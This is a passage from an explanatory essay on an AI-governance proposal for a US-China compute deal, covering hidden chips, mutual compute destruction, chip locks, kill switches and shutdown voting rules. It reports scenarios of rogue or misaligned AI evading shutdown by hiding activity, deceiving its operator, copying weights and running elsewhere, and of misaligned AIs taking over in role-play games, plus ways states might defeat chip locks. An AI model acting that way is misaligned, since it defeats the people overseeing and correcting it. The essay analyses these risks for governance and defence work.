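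The AI Futures Project also calculated that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. In one branch of its scenario, the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret project underneath a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that this project would both stay undetected and move fast enough to win at less than 10%.

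The decade is at least consistent with the paper's rule about compute and speed. If that rule also holds for small projects, a project with 1.5% of the original compute would need about 19 years to make the progress that all of it would make in one. A secret project could shorten that by copying published research.

Someone may still fear that a small hidden project could succeed quickly. Kokotajlo answers that if 1% of the chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months with the rest, and the world would need a deal even more urgently. That is a good argument against relying on the status quo, but it doesn't help the deal survive, because in such a world the hidden project could win.

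A breakthrough that made advanced AI possible on modest hardware would have the same effect. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably find and publish such a breakthrough, and that the plan does too little to stop them. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, another commenter responds to a similar worry by saying that sudden leaps using far less compute than usual have been rare. This is somewhat reassuring for a deal that lasts a few years, but less so for one that lasts until 2040 and requires every company to publish its methods.

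#### Old chips and new ones

The 98.5% figure applies to chips that already exist when the deal begins. Losing track of the other 1.5% is a minor problem, but losing track of the same share of chips made afterwards would be far worse. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, factories add about 97 times the original stock in five years, and 1.5% of that is 1.45 times the original stock. Hidden projects would then have more compute than the whole world had when the deal began. By the paper's rule, they could finish a one-year explosion in about nine months.

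To keep the hidden stock below a tenth of the original after five years, the inspectors could lose no more than about one new chip in 1,100. That may be achievable, since counting chips as they leave a handful of factories is much easier than hunting for chips sold years ago. A hidden stock that can't be resupplied also shrinks over time. A commenter on the project's announcement believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use.

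#### What outsiders can find today

Independent estimates of illicit chips are much less precise than the paper's figure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate, which excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, exceeds the size of the secret project in the scenario.

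The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips, many of which may be in ordinary commercial data centres. Kokotajlo argues that it matters more for a deal that the Chinese government knows where its chips are than that the US government does. If the Chinese government has lost track of them, it can't prove its good faith even when it wants to. He would therefore either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them.

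Epoch AI also tries to work out who owns the world's AI chips, using chipmakers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its separate directory of individual data centres covered only about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025. Neither effort is a fair test of the 98.5% estimate, because Epoch AI has no power to demand customer records or inspect buildings, but the contrast shows how much that estimate relies on cooperation. Beijing has no control over Nvidia's and TSMC's records, but it does over those of Huawei and SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer. As more of China's compute comes from these two firms, a government that wanted to hide chips would have more influence over the evidence.

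### What destruction would not reverse

Destroying every data centre built since the deal would remove most of the world's compute, but it would not return the countries to their 2029 capabilities. Everyone would still know the algorithms that companies had published since then, and engineers would still have their training and experience.

Model weights might survive too. The plan gives each site a data connection so slow that copying the weights through it would take decades, and guards search people for storage drives as they leave. That should stop a thief or an escaping AI. Forethought is more worried about an owner that prepares to leave the agreement by disabling the monitoring, carrying out a secret intelligence explosion and steadily copying the weights elsewhere. If the rival then destroyed the machines, the owner would still have the weights, giving it a head start once it rebuilt.

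Destroyed computing power could be rebuilt quickly if chip factories survived, and billions of robots, if they existed, could soon replace the factories too. The plan therefore has the United States and China each confine their factories and robots to special economic zones that the other could easily destroy. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would wreck most of the physical economy.

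One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather dismantle the chip supply chain at the outset. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories, the most advanced chipmaking machines and the equipment that produces those machines, and disperse the teams that know how to use them. The commenter expects that if the deal later failed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to catch up. Someone from the plan's side replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Their main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more dangerous if everyone else had stopped.

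According to Forethought, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%, and by 2040 they have 35% and 20%. If each then lost everything but its cold storage, the ratio would go from less than two to one back to ten to one in America's favour. China would still keep the published algorithms and, most likely, up-to-date chip technology, so it would be better placed than before the deal.

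Hidden chips make the reset even less complete, because each side can destroy only the chips it can reach. Suppose that China makes a fifth of all chips built in the five years after the deal and hides 1.5% of its own production. Those hidden chips would equal 29% of the world's original stock, more than three times what China started with. After both sides destroyed the other new chips, China would have 37 units of compute, up from 8, and the United States would have 80, the same as at the start. The hidden chips would have been too few to matter while the deal was working. This example assumes the same 2.5-fold growth as before and uses China's 2040 share of the stock as its share of production.

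Kokotajlo thinks a collapse of the deal would leave the world no worse off than without a deal, and perhaps somewhat better off, because scientists would have learned more about controlling AI and more people would understand the danger. That is plausible if the compute is actually destroyed, but otherwise both governments would race with the much larger stock of compute.

### Would anyone press the button?

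Nuclear deterrence works because a country that fires first expects the other to fire back. Forethought argues that the same logic makes the threat to destroy compute less believable, because fear of retaliation would keep China from punishing the United States for breaking the deal. If China destroyed America's data centres, America would destroy China's, whereas both countries would keep theirs if China did nothing. China's loss would be certain, enormous and immediate, and the attack might not even stop the Americans if they had already copied their model weights.

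Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, pressed him on this point, which she credited to the researcher Tom Davidson. Kokotajlo agreed that the damage would be huge and said he intended it to be. He wants governments to delete each other's compute only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's intelligence explosion, and not over a tariff. They would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. For example, if a Chinese company began work on AI that learned continuously on the job, and Washington thought this dangerous but not catastrophic, it might threaten tariffs or new controls.

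In the earlier model of a shut-off right, the holder acts only if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its loss from retaliation, which here is the loss of its own new data centres. Suppose the harm from a rival's breakout is 200. In the deal's first year, the holder's new data centres might be worth only 10, so it would act if it were more than 5% sure of a breach. Once they were worth 150, it would have to be more than 75% sure. At 250, it would not act even if it were certain of a breach.

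The harm from a breakout might grow too, because a faster explosion is more dangerous, but it might not grow as quickly as the economy's dependence on AI. Kokotajlo observes that both sides have more reason to keep the deal each year, since they would have more to lose. Their growing dependence on AI also makes each side less willing to punish the other for breaking the deal.

Rodriguez asked what would happen if both governments declined to blow up their economies. Kokotajlo imagined a new American president who is enthusiastic about AI, and companies that say they have found a safe way to build superintelligence. Other countries are not convinced, but they do nothing because they think things will probably be fine. The United States goes ahead, expecting them not to act. Kokotajlo conceded that this could end badly, but he thought it better than the present course because the world would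 have had several years to study the problem, and governments would have pressed the button if the risk had looked high enough.

That reply relies on governments judging the risk correctly and quickly. If the explosion takes two weeks, a cabinet that spends four days on the evidence has used more than a quarter of the time. A state that wanted to break the deal would also do better to move gradually and make plausible safety claims, so that no single step seemed worth destroying an economy over. The threat is therefore much more useful against an open sprint than against a slow breach.

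Forethought is also concerned about what happens when a third power catches up. If some of Europe's data centres were within America's reach and others within China's, the United States could no longer stop a European breakout on its own. It would have to rely on China, which might be working with Europe. To keep states from hesitating to strike, Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but few governments would willingly give AI that power over war and peace.

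Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that a government might act too soon. Nuclear forces can survive a first strike and hit back, whereas these data centres are valuable and deliberately exposed. In a crisis, each side might fear losing its power over the other's compute and use that power while it still could.

### Why either side might sign

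China's strongest reason to sign is that it is losing the race. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously, and that they won't want a deal while they hold both views. They may change their minds if they conclude that America's advantage in compute will last and that superintelligence is only a few years off. A deal would then get them out of a race they expected to lose. It would also let Chinese companies catch up by using published American methods.

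Friedman doubts that better information would persuade Beijing to accept the plan. Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under international inspection. The plan would expose research with military uses and limit the Party's freedom to use AI. Friedman also considers the Chinese state badly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure, although it is very good at building infrastructure and directing companies.

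China might also sign in bad faith. The AI Futures Project estimated that a covert project would have a low chance of winning, and a reader of its blog suggested in reply that slowing America could be a goal in itself. China could sign, keep a secret project going and benefit even if the project never won. The estimate doesn't rule this out, because it only covers whether cheating would bring victory.

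American leaders would have to give up more. Kokotajlo offers them three independent reasons to do so. An AI that nobody controls would threaten Americans as much as anyone. A race could also end with a president or a chief executive commanding an army of superintelligent machines, which should worry anyone who wants America to beat China because America is a democracy. And a rival that expects to lose everything may start a war first.

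Forethought accepts the first of these concerns but still worries that if the deal broke down and neither side destroyed anything, China would enter the new race much stronger than it is today. Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator, but judges that the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination. Kokotajlo replies that the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout, and that getting the algorithms would help China less than it seems because Chinese intelligence is probably stealing them already.

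Friedman's best point is that the terms that would attract Beijing, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Good inspection can't solve this, because the dispute would be over the terms rather than compliance with them. There might be a version both could accept, perhaps with a slower transfer of technology, but the paper leaves the bargaining to diplomats.

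An American president couldn't impose the plan alone. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Other countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, have their own demands, and Friedman expects them to bargain hard. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could take back.

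Kokotajlo has moved some way in this direction. He told 80,000 Hours that he wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. One possible rule would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He argues that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones, and that it would give Beijing more reason to take an American offer seriously.

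He thinks the United States is probably the less likely of the two to want a deal, because it is ahead. But he warns against assuming that today's politics will last. Washington and Moscow were virtually enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and then they planned the war against Germany together while continuing to spy on each other. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, finds the arguments against an AI deal no stronger than those against limiting nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. That is modest encouragement, since the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on nuclear limits at the time.

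### The authors' odds

The authors don't expect governments to adopt their plan. 80,000 Hours reports that they put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5% to 20%, while Friedman reports individual authors' estimates of 3% to 15%. The ranges may differ because the first includes similar plans, or because the authors changed their minds. Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*.

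Friedman also cites the authors' estimate that a deal would have roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% a year, or about 28% over the first five years, by which time the world would have 98 times as much compute as at the start (assuming 2.5-fold growth each year). This pessimism has some basis. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between Washington and Moscow limited nuclear arsenals for decades before the last one expired in 2026.

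Kokotajlo's group has also run about a hundred role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. Around ten began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two games, the players limited the amount of compute without checking how it was used. They made little progress on safety, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Role-play is weak evidence about what real governments would do, especially when the players start by assuming the hardest agreement to get, but it shows how a deal could fail through a change of leadership, without anyone cheating.

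Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carried out the plan. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system they believe is safe, probably in the deal's early years. The threat of mutual compute destruction would do little to prevent that, because a rival government that made the same mistake would see no reason to destroy the compute.

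## How a rival could disable a data centre

A threat to shut down a rival's compute depends on a practical way to do it. Plan A requires a method that could eliminate a country's new data centres in a crisis, while a milder shut-off right might only need to stop one building for a week. The options include locks inside the chips, control over a site's cables and power, and placing data centres where the rival's troops or missiles can easily reach them. The table compares these options, with rough timings, assuming that someone has already decided to act.

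| Method | Speed | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding permission from locked chips | Hours to days, until the current permission runs out | Yes, by renewing permission | Every chip with a working lock, even in a hidden site | Only through the services that stop |
| Cutting network cables | Minutes, if the operators cooperate | Yes | One site, and computing inside it can continue | Only through the services that stop |
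| Cutting electricity | Seconds for the grid, much longer with backup power | Yes | One site, perhaps with its neighbours | Other customers may lose power |
| Seizing the site | Hours to days | Only if the chips survive | One site | Possible fighting |
| Missiles or drones | Minutes to hours | No | Any site the attacker can find and hit | Deaths, and a risk of war |

Chip locks have the widest reach and do the least direct harm, but nobody has yet built one that would stop a determined state. Missiles need no new technology but are the most likely to start a war.

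### A lock inside each chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed public design for a chip lock. It scatters thousands of small security circuits across every AI chip. Each circuit controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and blocks that work unless it has recently received permission. The process has five steps:

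1. The circuit generates a long random number, which cryptographers call a nonce.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to whoever authorises its use. In a deal between rivals, this would be the other state.
3. If the other state approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed reply is a licence that works only for that number.
4. The circuit checks the signature against a matching public key, which the factory has wired permanently into the chip.
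5. If the signature is genuine, the circuit adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation subtracts one, and the circuit stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

Anyone with the public key can verify a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The chip holds only the public key, so a thief who took it apart would not find the secret one. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie calculates that even after some 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

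The large number of circuits makes the lock hard to break. An attacker usually has to succeed only once against a computer's defences, but here they would have to defeat most of the circuits on a chip without damaging the parts those circuits control, because a few broken parts would spoil the whole calculation. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add the protections that bank cards and payment terminals have. But even at three times the size, the circuits would take up only 1.5% of the chip, so the objection has more to do with power and design effort than with space.

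#### Why silence means stop

A simpler lock would keep the chip running until it received an "off" signal. Petrie rejects this because the signal can't reliably reach chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and offline. Those are the chips a rival would most want to stop. With a dead-man switch, the rival doesn't have to find them. Locked chips moved from a declared data centre to a secret one would stop working once their allowance ran out.

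A broken cable can prevent licences from being renewed, just as a hostile decision can. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore the connection, and emergency routes such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage drives. But a longer licence also gives a cheat more time. By the AI Futures Project's rule relating compute to the speed of AI progress, a one-year intelligence explosion would take about two weeks with the compute available five years into a deal. If chips had three days left on their licences when the rival stopped signing new ones, the cheat could complete a fifth of the explosion before the chips stopped. Half-day licences would reduce that to less than 4%, but any communications failure longer than half a day could halt every locked data centre in the country.

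The allowance is measured in operations, not hours, so an owner who ran chips slowly for a few weeks could build up a reserve. A treaty would therefore need to cap how much allowance a chip can store. The allowance also starts at zero whenever a chip is switched on, so a data centre that lost power and communications couldn't restart until a new licence arrived. A rival could refuse to sign new licences and then interrupt the site's electricity, which would erase the remaining allowance at once unless the backup power worked.

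The rival could also slow a site down by signing fewer licences, a small penalty of the kind Schelling recommended. Petrie thinks later versions of the lock might permit some AI models or tasks and refuse others. A government could then stop a suspicious training run without interrupting a hospital's AI, but the lock would have to be much more complicated.

Renewing a licence means sending out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers from each chip, or roughly a gigabyte from a site with 100,000 chips. Plan A is meant to keep data connections too slow for anyone to copy the model weights, but a thief could disguise stolen data as these random numbers. Any circuit whose real number the thief replaced would not get a valid licence, so large thefts would start to shut the chips down.

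#### How well the lock would hold

Petrie considers several ways to defeat the lock. Someone might find a flaw in the cryptography, tamper with the circuits or alter the chip before it leaves the factory. The main protection would be to include circuits of several different designs in each chip, so that one flaw would not unlock all of them.

The design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Petrie treats stopping a government that openly tries to unlock its own chips as a more ambitious test. In a deal between Washington and Beijing, such a government would be the main opponent.

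Ansari thinks a state with excellent laboratories could break into individual chips but couldn't afford to do it thousands of times. It would do better to insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which would appear in every chip from that production run. For this reason, Ansari argues that locks don't have to be unbreakable. Against a state, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, as in nuclear safeguards. That is a reasonable standard for routine checks, but evidence found six months later would be little use against a two-week intelligence explosion.

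### Whose lock is it?

Suppose American chips have a lock that stops them from running without China's permission. An American company designs them, probably for manufacture in Taiwan, and China holds the signing key. China would worry that the designers had hidden a way around the lock. Washington would worry that the lock did something else as well, perhaps leaking data or corrupting calculations. If China bought American chips, as it still does under licence, it would also worry that they contained a secret switch that only Washington could use.

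The signing key is the easiest part to share out. China could create both keys itself, keep the secret one at home and give the factory only the public one. The factory could then build the circuit that checks permissions without being able to issue them. Some of Petrie's alternative circuits would suit rivals less well because they use a secret stored in both the chip and the authoriser's records. Whoever loaded that secret into the chip could copy it and issue their own permissions. These circuits are meant to protect against a failure of public-key cryptography, but they would require China to trust the factory.

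The circuit design is also manageable because a security circuit is tiny compared with the rest of the chip. Engineers from both sides could agree on a published design and examine all of it. Ansari notes that an alternative lock, from Petrie and several colleagues, would use open-source components so that the public could check it.

The rest of the chip is harder to check, because a hidden route around the lock could be anywhere. Petrie proposes checking the chip's physical layout and making sure that every route for computing or moving data passes through several security circuits. Chinese engineers would therefore have to study the complete layout of America's best chips. The US government restricts sales of those chips to China and would be reluctant to share the layout. American engineers would want the same access to Huawei's designs.

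Inspectors would also have to confirm that the factory had followed the approved design. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If a government wanted 10,000 unlocked chips from a production run of one million, it would have to alter 1% of them. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would then have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the government altered only one chip in a thousand, they would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. A secret switch meant to disable a whole country's chips would be in nearly all of them, so a very small sample would be enough.

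These calculations assume that inspectors would recognise an altered circuit among tens of billions of transistors, and that nobody removed the altered chips before the inspectors took their sample. If either assumption is wrong, the unlocked chips would become hidden compute, which the lock was meant to prevent.

### What exists now, and what needs new chips

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the tools that governments might use to stop AI development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They found no technological obstacle to data-centre controls on chips, such as kill switches or limits on the connections between chips. They gave their lowest rating, meaning that no working prototype exists, to controls built into the chips and to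 methods for checking that new chips contain them.

Ansari's survey of 20 hardware measures, published in April 2026, gives a similar picture. It classes physical inspection as usable now, whereas chip off-switches and remote disablement still need research and development. It considers remote disablement speculative politically, because few countries would accept it. The options fall into three groups:

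| Readiness | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Inspectors, power monitoring, switches on a building's electricity and cables | Rivals need access to the site |
| Could be added to some existing chips | Licences enforced by firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip | The owner has the chip and may find a single point to attack |
| Needs new chips | Thousands of embedded circuits, or one sealed processor that supervises the chip | Years of development, then years of replacing old chips |

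A firmware lock could come soonest. The H100 already accepts only software with an approved signature, and it can prove some facts about its own condition to an outside computer. The research organisation RAND has described a scheme in which a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Intel already sells processors with features that stay locked until customers pay for them. But Nvidia designed the H100's protections for cloud customers who share machines, and they don't protect the chip from physical attack. Petrie has also proposed a firmware lock as a quick first step, but developed the embedded circuits partly because an attacker might defeat firmware at a single point.

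Ansari prefers the sealed processor for international agreements because engineers could focus on protecting one enclosure. The processor would inspect everything passing in and out of the chip, and nobody has published an estimate of how much that would slow the chip. It would also give an attacker a single target, unlike Petrie's scattered circuits.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If the companies started in January 2027, the first chips with these controls would be ready between mid-2028 and early 2031. Plan A's deal begins in 2029, so its first new data centres might have to open without proper built-in controls.

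The four years needed to replace old chips may be less of a problem, because the stock of chips is growing so fast. If every new chip had a lock and the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, locked chips would provide 60% of the total after one year and 84% after two. Plan A also aims to put only post-deal chips at risk. Any delay in developing the lock would therefore hurt the plan more than the slow retirement of unlocked chips.

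### Switching off the building

Until better chips arrive, governments would have to rely on ways of shutting down the site itself. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explain that an AI system has possible switches at every level, from its software and network connections to its chips and buildings. Whoever has technical control over a switch may not be the company that built the AI. Switches also differ in how much they shut off. At the network level, an operator might block one internet address or a large group of them. At the hardware level, it might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

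Broader shutdowns cause more disruption, so Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive action that would stop the incident. Officials have to find out where the AI is running, who controls the relevant switch and how to contact them, then confirm that the shutdown worked. A treaty could settle most of this in advance by listing the switches at each declared site and naming their operators.

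It would still need laws that let those people act. In October 2026, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's electricity fast enough. They were considering an AI that had escaped its operator's control, and they placed a power cut at the end of six increasingly drastic responses:

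| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running elsewhere |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
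| Force others to cut its network connections | Internet and data-centre companies | Officials miss one route, or lack suitable legal powers |
| Cut electricity from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it moves abroad |

If private companies wouldn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Colgan and colleagues consider the electricity grid a weak backstop at best. Backup power is designed to keep data centres running when they lose their grid connection, as it did in two recent events, so anyone who wanted to stop a site would also have to disable its batteries and generators.

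More sites may also rely less on the grid in future. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that American developers are building power plants beside their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and are doing so faster than developers in most other large economies. A utility could not cut off power to a site that generated all its own electricity.

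The Brown study deliberately leaves out a catastrophe so serious that officials might quickly set aside the usual legal obstacles. It instead considers an AI that a medium-sized company has adapted for commercial hacking and runs on rented machines. The AI breaks into hospitals and utilities and shows its operator false records. A treaty violation at a declared site would be easier to handle in some ways, because everyone would know where the machines were. Shutting down one building would also be easier than stopping an AI that had spread across personal computers, which Barnett and colleagues think may be impossible.

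But the treaty case is harder if the government itself is cheating. China couldn't rely on American officials to cut the power to a secret American project, even if they had the legal authority. For the threat to restrain Washington, China's own staff would need access to the switches for the grid supply, batteries and generators. They could then cut the power very quickly if American guards didn't stop them. Washington could also expel them beforehand, though that would warn Beijing that something was wrong.

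Congress could give officials clear powers to honour a justified shutdown request, which would help when a private company had broken the rules against the government's wishes. In September 2026, California's governor ordered work on an AI kill switch, and members of Congress have proposed legislation on the subject. Colgan and colleagues say that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and do too little to make the shutdown work.

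Shutting down one building may not stop the project either. Ansari reports that companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on machines spread across continents. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced AI. If it can, a rival would need to control many smaller sites, and locks inside the chips would become more useful than a switch on the largest building.

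### Data centres built to be lost

Kokotajlo wants chip locks but doesn't want Plan A to depend on them alone. Someone might find a way around the locks, and politicians may reasonably distrust devices they can't understand. So the plan also puts new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, which he described to 80,000 Hours as a blunter method that would be harder to fool. If the rival came to seize a site, he expects the staff would destroy their own chips first.

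He compares this with data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington. To disable those, China would have to fire missiles at them, which could easily start a world war. An attack in Mongolia would still be very dangerous, but it would not strike American territory.

Under Plan A, both countries would give up a protection they have now. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that most American and Chinese data centres will remain inside their own borders, where they are harder to attack. Plan A might also make AI services worse, because it would send far more than its training runs abroad. According to Brookings, companies can train a model almost anywhere, but answering customers' questions works better when the computers are nearby.

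#### Seizure

A seized data centre would be valuable if its chips still worked, so China might be tempted to find an excuse to take one. Williamson warned of this temptation with commercial hostages.

If American chips needed only China's permission to run, the chip locks wouldn't stop China from capturing the site and authorising their use itself. To prevent that, the staff would have to destroy every important chip in time, or the locks would have to require America's permission as well. Petrie notes that future versions could require approval from several parties. If both governments had to approve, neither could use the chips alone. America could then also stop the chips by withholding its permission, which is acceptable because it owns them.

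#### Defence

Forethought warns that the owner might prepare to defend its data centres before anyone discovers the breach. The owner could secretly disable the chip locks, disrupt the rival's military and fly in troops. Forethought suggests banning the owner's armed forces from the site and from anywhere near the host country.

Geography would help enforce the ban on owners defending their data centres. American reinforcements for a site in Mongolia would have to cross Chinese or Russian airspace, because the country is landlocked between the two. China would find it even harder to defend a site in Canada. But a data centre that its owner can't defend is also exposed to other countries, terrorists and saboteurs, so the host would have to protect it from everyone except the one country with a right to attack it.

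#### The 2026 attacks

On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. The article describes the attack as the first confirmed military strike on one of the giant cloud companies. Brookings reports that the drones damaged the buildings, interrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

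Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes someone asking who would insure a $20 billion data centre in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could destroy. Brookings says reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences are available but expensive, and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

So cheap drones might carry out part of Plan A's threat, but the March attacks are limited evidence for the rest. Damaging a cooling system or transformer can stop a large group of chips without destroying them, and the owner may be able to repair the building or move the chips. To eliminate the compute, a government would have to hit the chips themselves and then confirm that they were destroyed.

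The attacks also happened during a war that had already begun, so we can't infer from them whether America would go to war over the destruction of a data centre in Mongolia. They do show that a host country can be hit by foreign weapons because of someone else's conflict.

#### Evacuation

American engineers working in Mongolia, Mongolian staff and anyone living nearby would need a way to leave before an attack. Any warning would give the owner time to resist or to copy its models. But a short warning of six hours would take up less than 2% of an intelligence explosion that lasted two weeks, and Plan A's slow data connections would limit how much the owner could copy if they still worked as intended.

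The rival could first stop signing licences, then tell everyone to leave, and destroy the site only if the owner refused inspection or the machines kept running. This would give the owner a chance to correct a mistake before anyone died. But if the rival suspected the owner had disabled the locks, it might think even six hours was too long to wait. A treaty would need to set the warning period in advance, place the sites far from towns and provide transport for the staff.

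#### What the host would want

Rodriguez, the interviewer, said she might protest against such a plan if she were a Canadian citizen. Kokotajlo replied that the governments could choose another country, such as Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry. It might accept data centres in exchange for money, ownership of some of them or information about what they were doing. He thinks several countries would welcome the geopolitical power that came with hosting them.

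The Gulf states are a partial precedent. They have attracted American data centres with cheap energy, investment and permissive rules. Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the Emirates, and xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a growing mutual dependence, in which Washington needs the Gulf in order to expand AI quickly and the Gulf needs American technology. But those governments expect the data centres to survive, whereas Mongolia would have to accept that China might destroy its new industry because of something an American company had done.

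It would also have to agree beforehand to let Chinese forces enter, and Canada would have to give American forces the same permission. If a later government withdrew its consent, seizing the site would mean invading the host country. That would undo much of the benefit of putting the data centre there.

The host country would also gain power over the machines. Brookings warns that a foreign government can use its laws to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that moving a large data centre is expensive enough to give the host leverage in a dispute. Kokotajlo acknowledges that Mongolia or Canada could destroy the data centres. A deal between two rivals would therefore let at least two more governments stop the compute, even if the treaty gave them no shut-off rights.

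## Who may order a shutdown

A host country such as Mongolia or Canada would be able to shut down a foreign data centre on its territory. A treaty would also have to settle who has the right to order a shutdown and whose agreement they need. Few states would sign if one nervous government could cut off a rival's compute on its own, but requiring every government to agree would let a state that broke the treaty veto its own shutdown.

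### Four rules and two defaults

The loosest rule lets either rival order a shutdown alone, and a stricter one requires both to agree. A treaty could also give keys to several states and require a majority to use them, such as any three of five, or leave the decision to an international body with its own staff.

How each rule works depends on whether the chips keep running or stop when nobody acts. An ordinary switch lets them run until someone orders a stop, whereas a dead-man switch stops them unless someone keeps renewing their permission.

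| Who may stop the chips | Chips run until stopped | Chips stop unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Either rival alone | One order is enough | Chips need both signatures, so one refusal or one broken connection stops them |
| Both together | If one government is silent, the chips keep running | Chips accept either signature, so they stop only if both governments withhold it |
| Any three of five | Three governments must give the order | Chips need three signatures, so three absences stop them |
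| An international body | A deadlock leaves the chips running | A deadlock stops them |

Suppose each keyholder fails to send one renewal in 100, because of a cut cable, a strike or a deadlocked cabinet. If the chips need both rivals' signatures every day, they will stop by accident about seven times a year. If either signature is enough, they will stop about once in 27 years, and if any three of five are enough, about once in 280 years. (This assumes that the failures are unrelated and that one missed renewal stops the chips, which Petrie's longer licences would avoid.) An ordinary switch stops the chips only when it receives an order, so a cable that breaks on the day of a violation would leave the forbidden training running.

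### How often each rule goes wrong

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off in requiring more votes for a shutdown. Each keyholder judges a suspicious event separately. If nobody has cheated, each keyholder mistakenly votes for a shutdown 2% of the time. If somebody has cheated, each fails to vote for a shutdown 20% of the time, perhaps because the evidence is weak or it fears retaliation.

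Suppose two keyholders err independently, each with a 2% chance of ordering a wrongful shutdown and a 20% chance of missing a needed one. If either can act alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, and the chance of missing a needed one is 0.2², or 4%. If both must agree, the chance of a wrongful shutdown falls to 0.02², or 0.04%, but the chance of missing a needed one rises to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

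| Rule | Wrongful shutdown when nobody cheated | Missed shutdown when somebody did |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 2% | 20% |
| Either of two | 4% | 4% |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 36% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 5.8% |

For three of five, there are ten possible trios, and 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² accounts for nearly all of the 0.008%.

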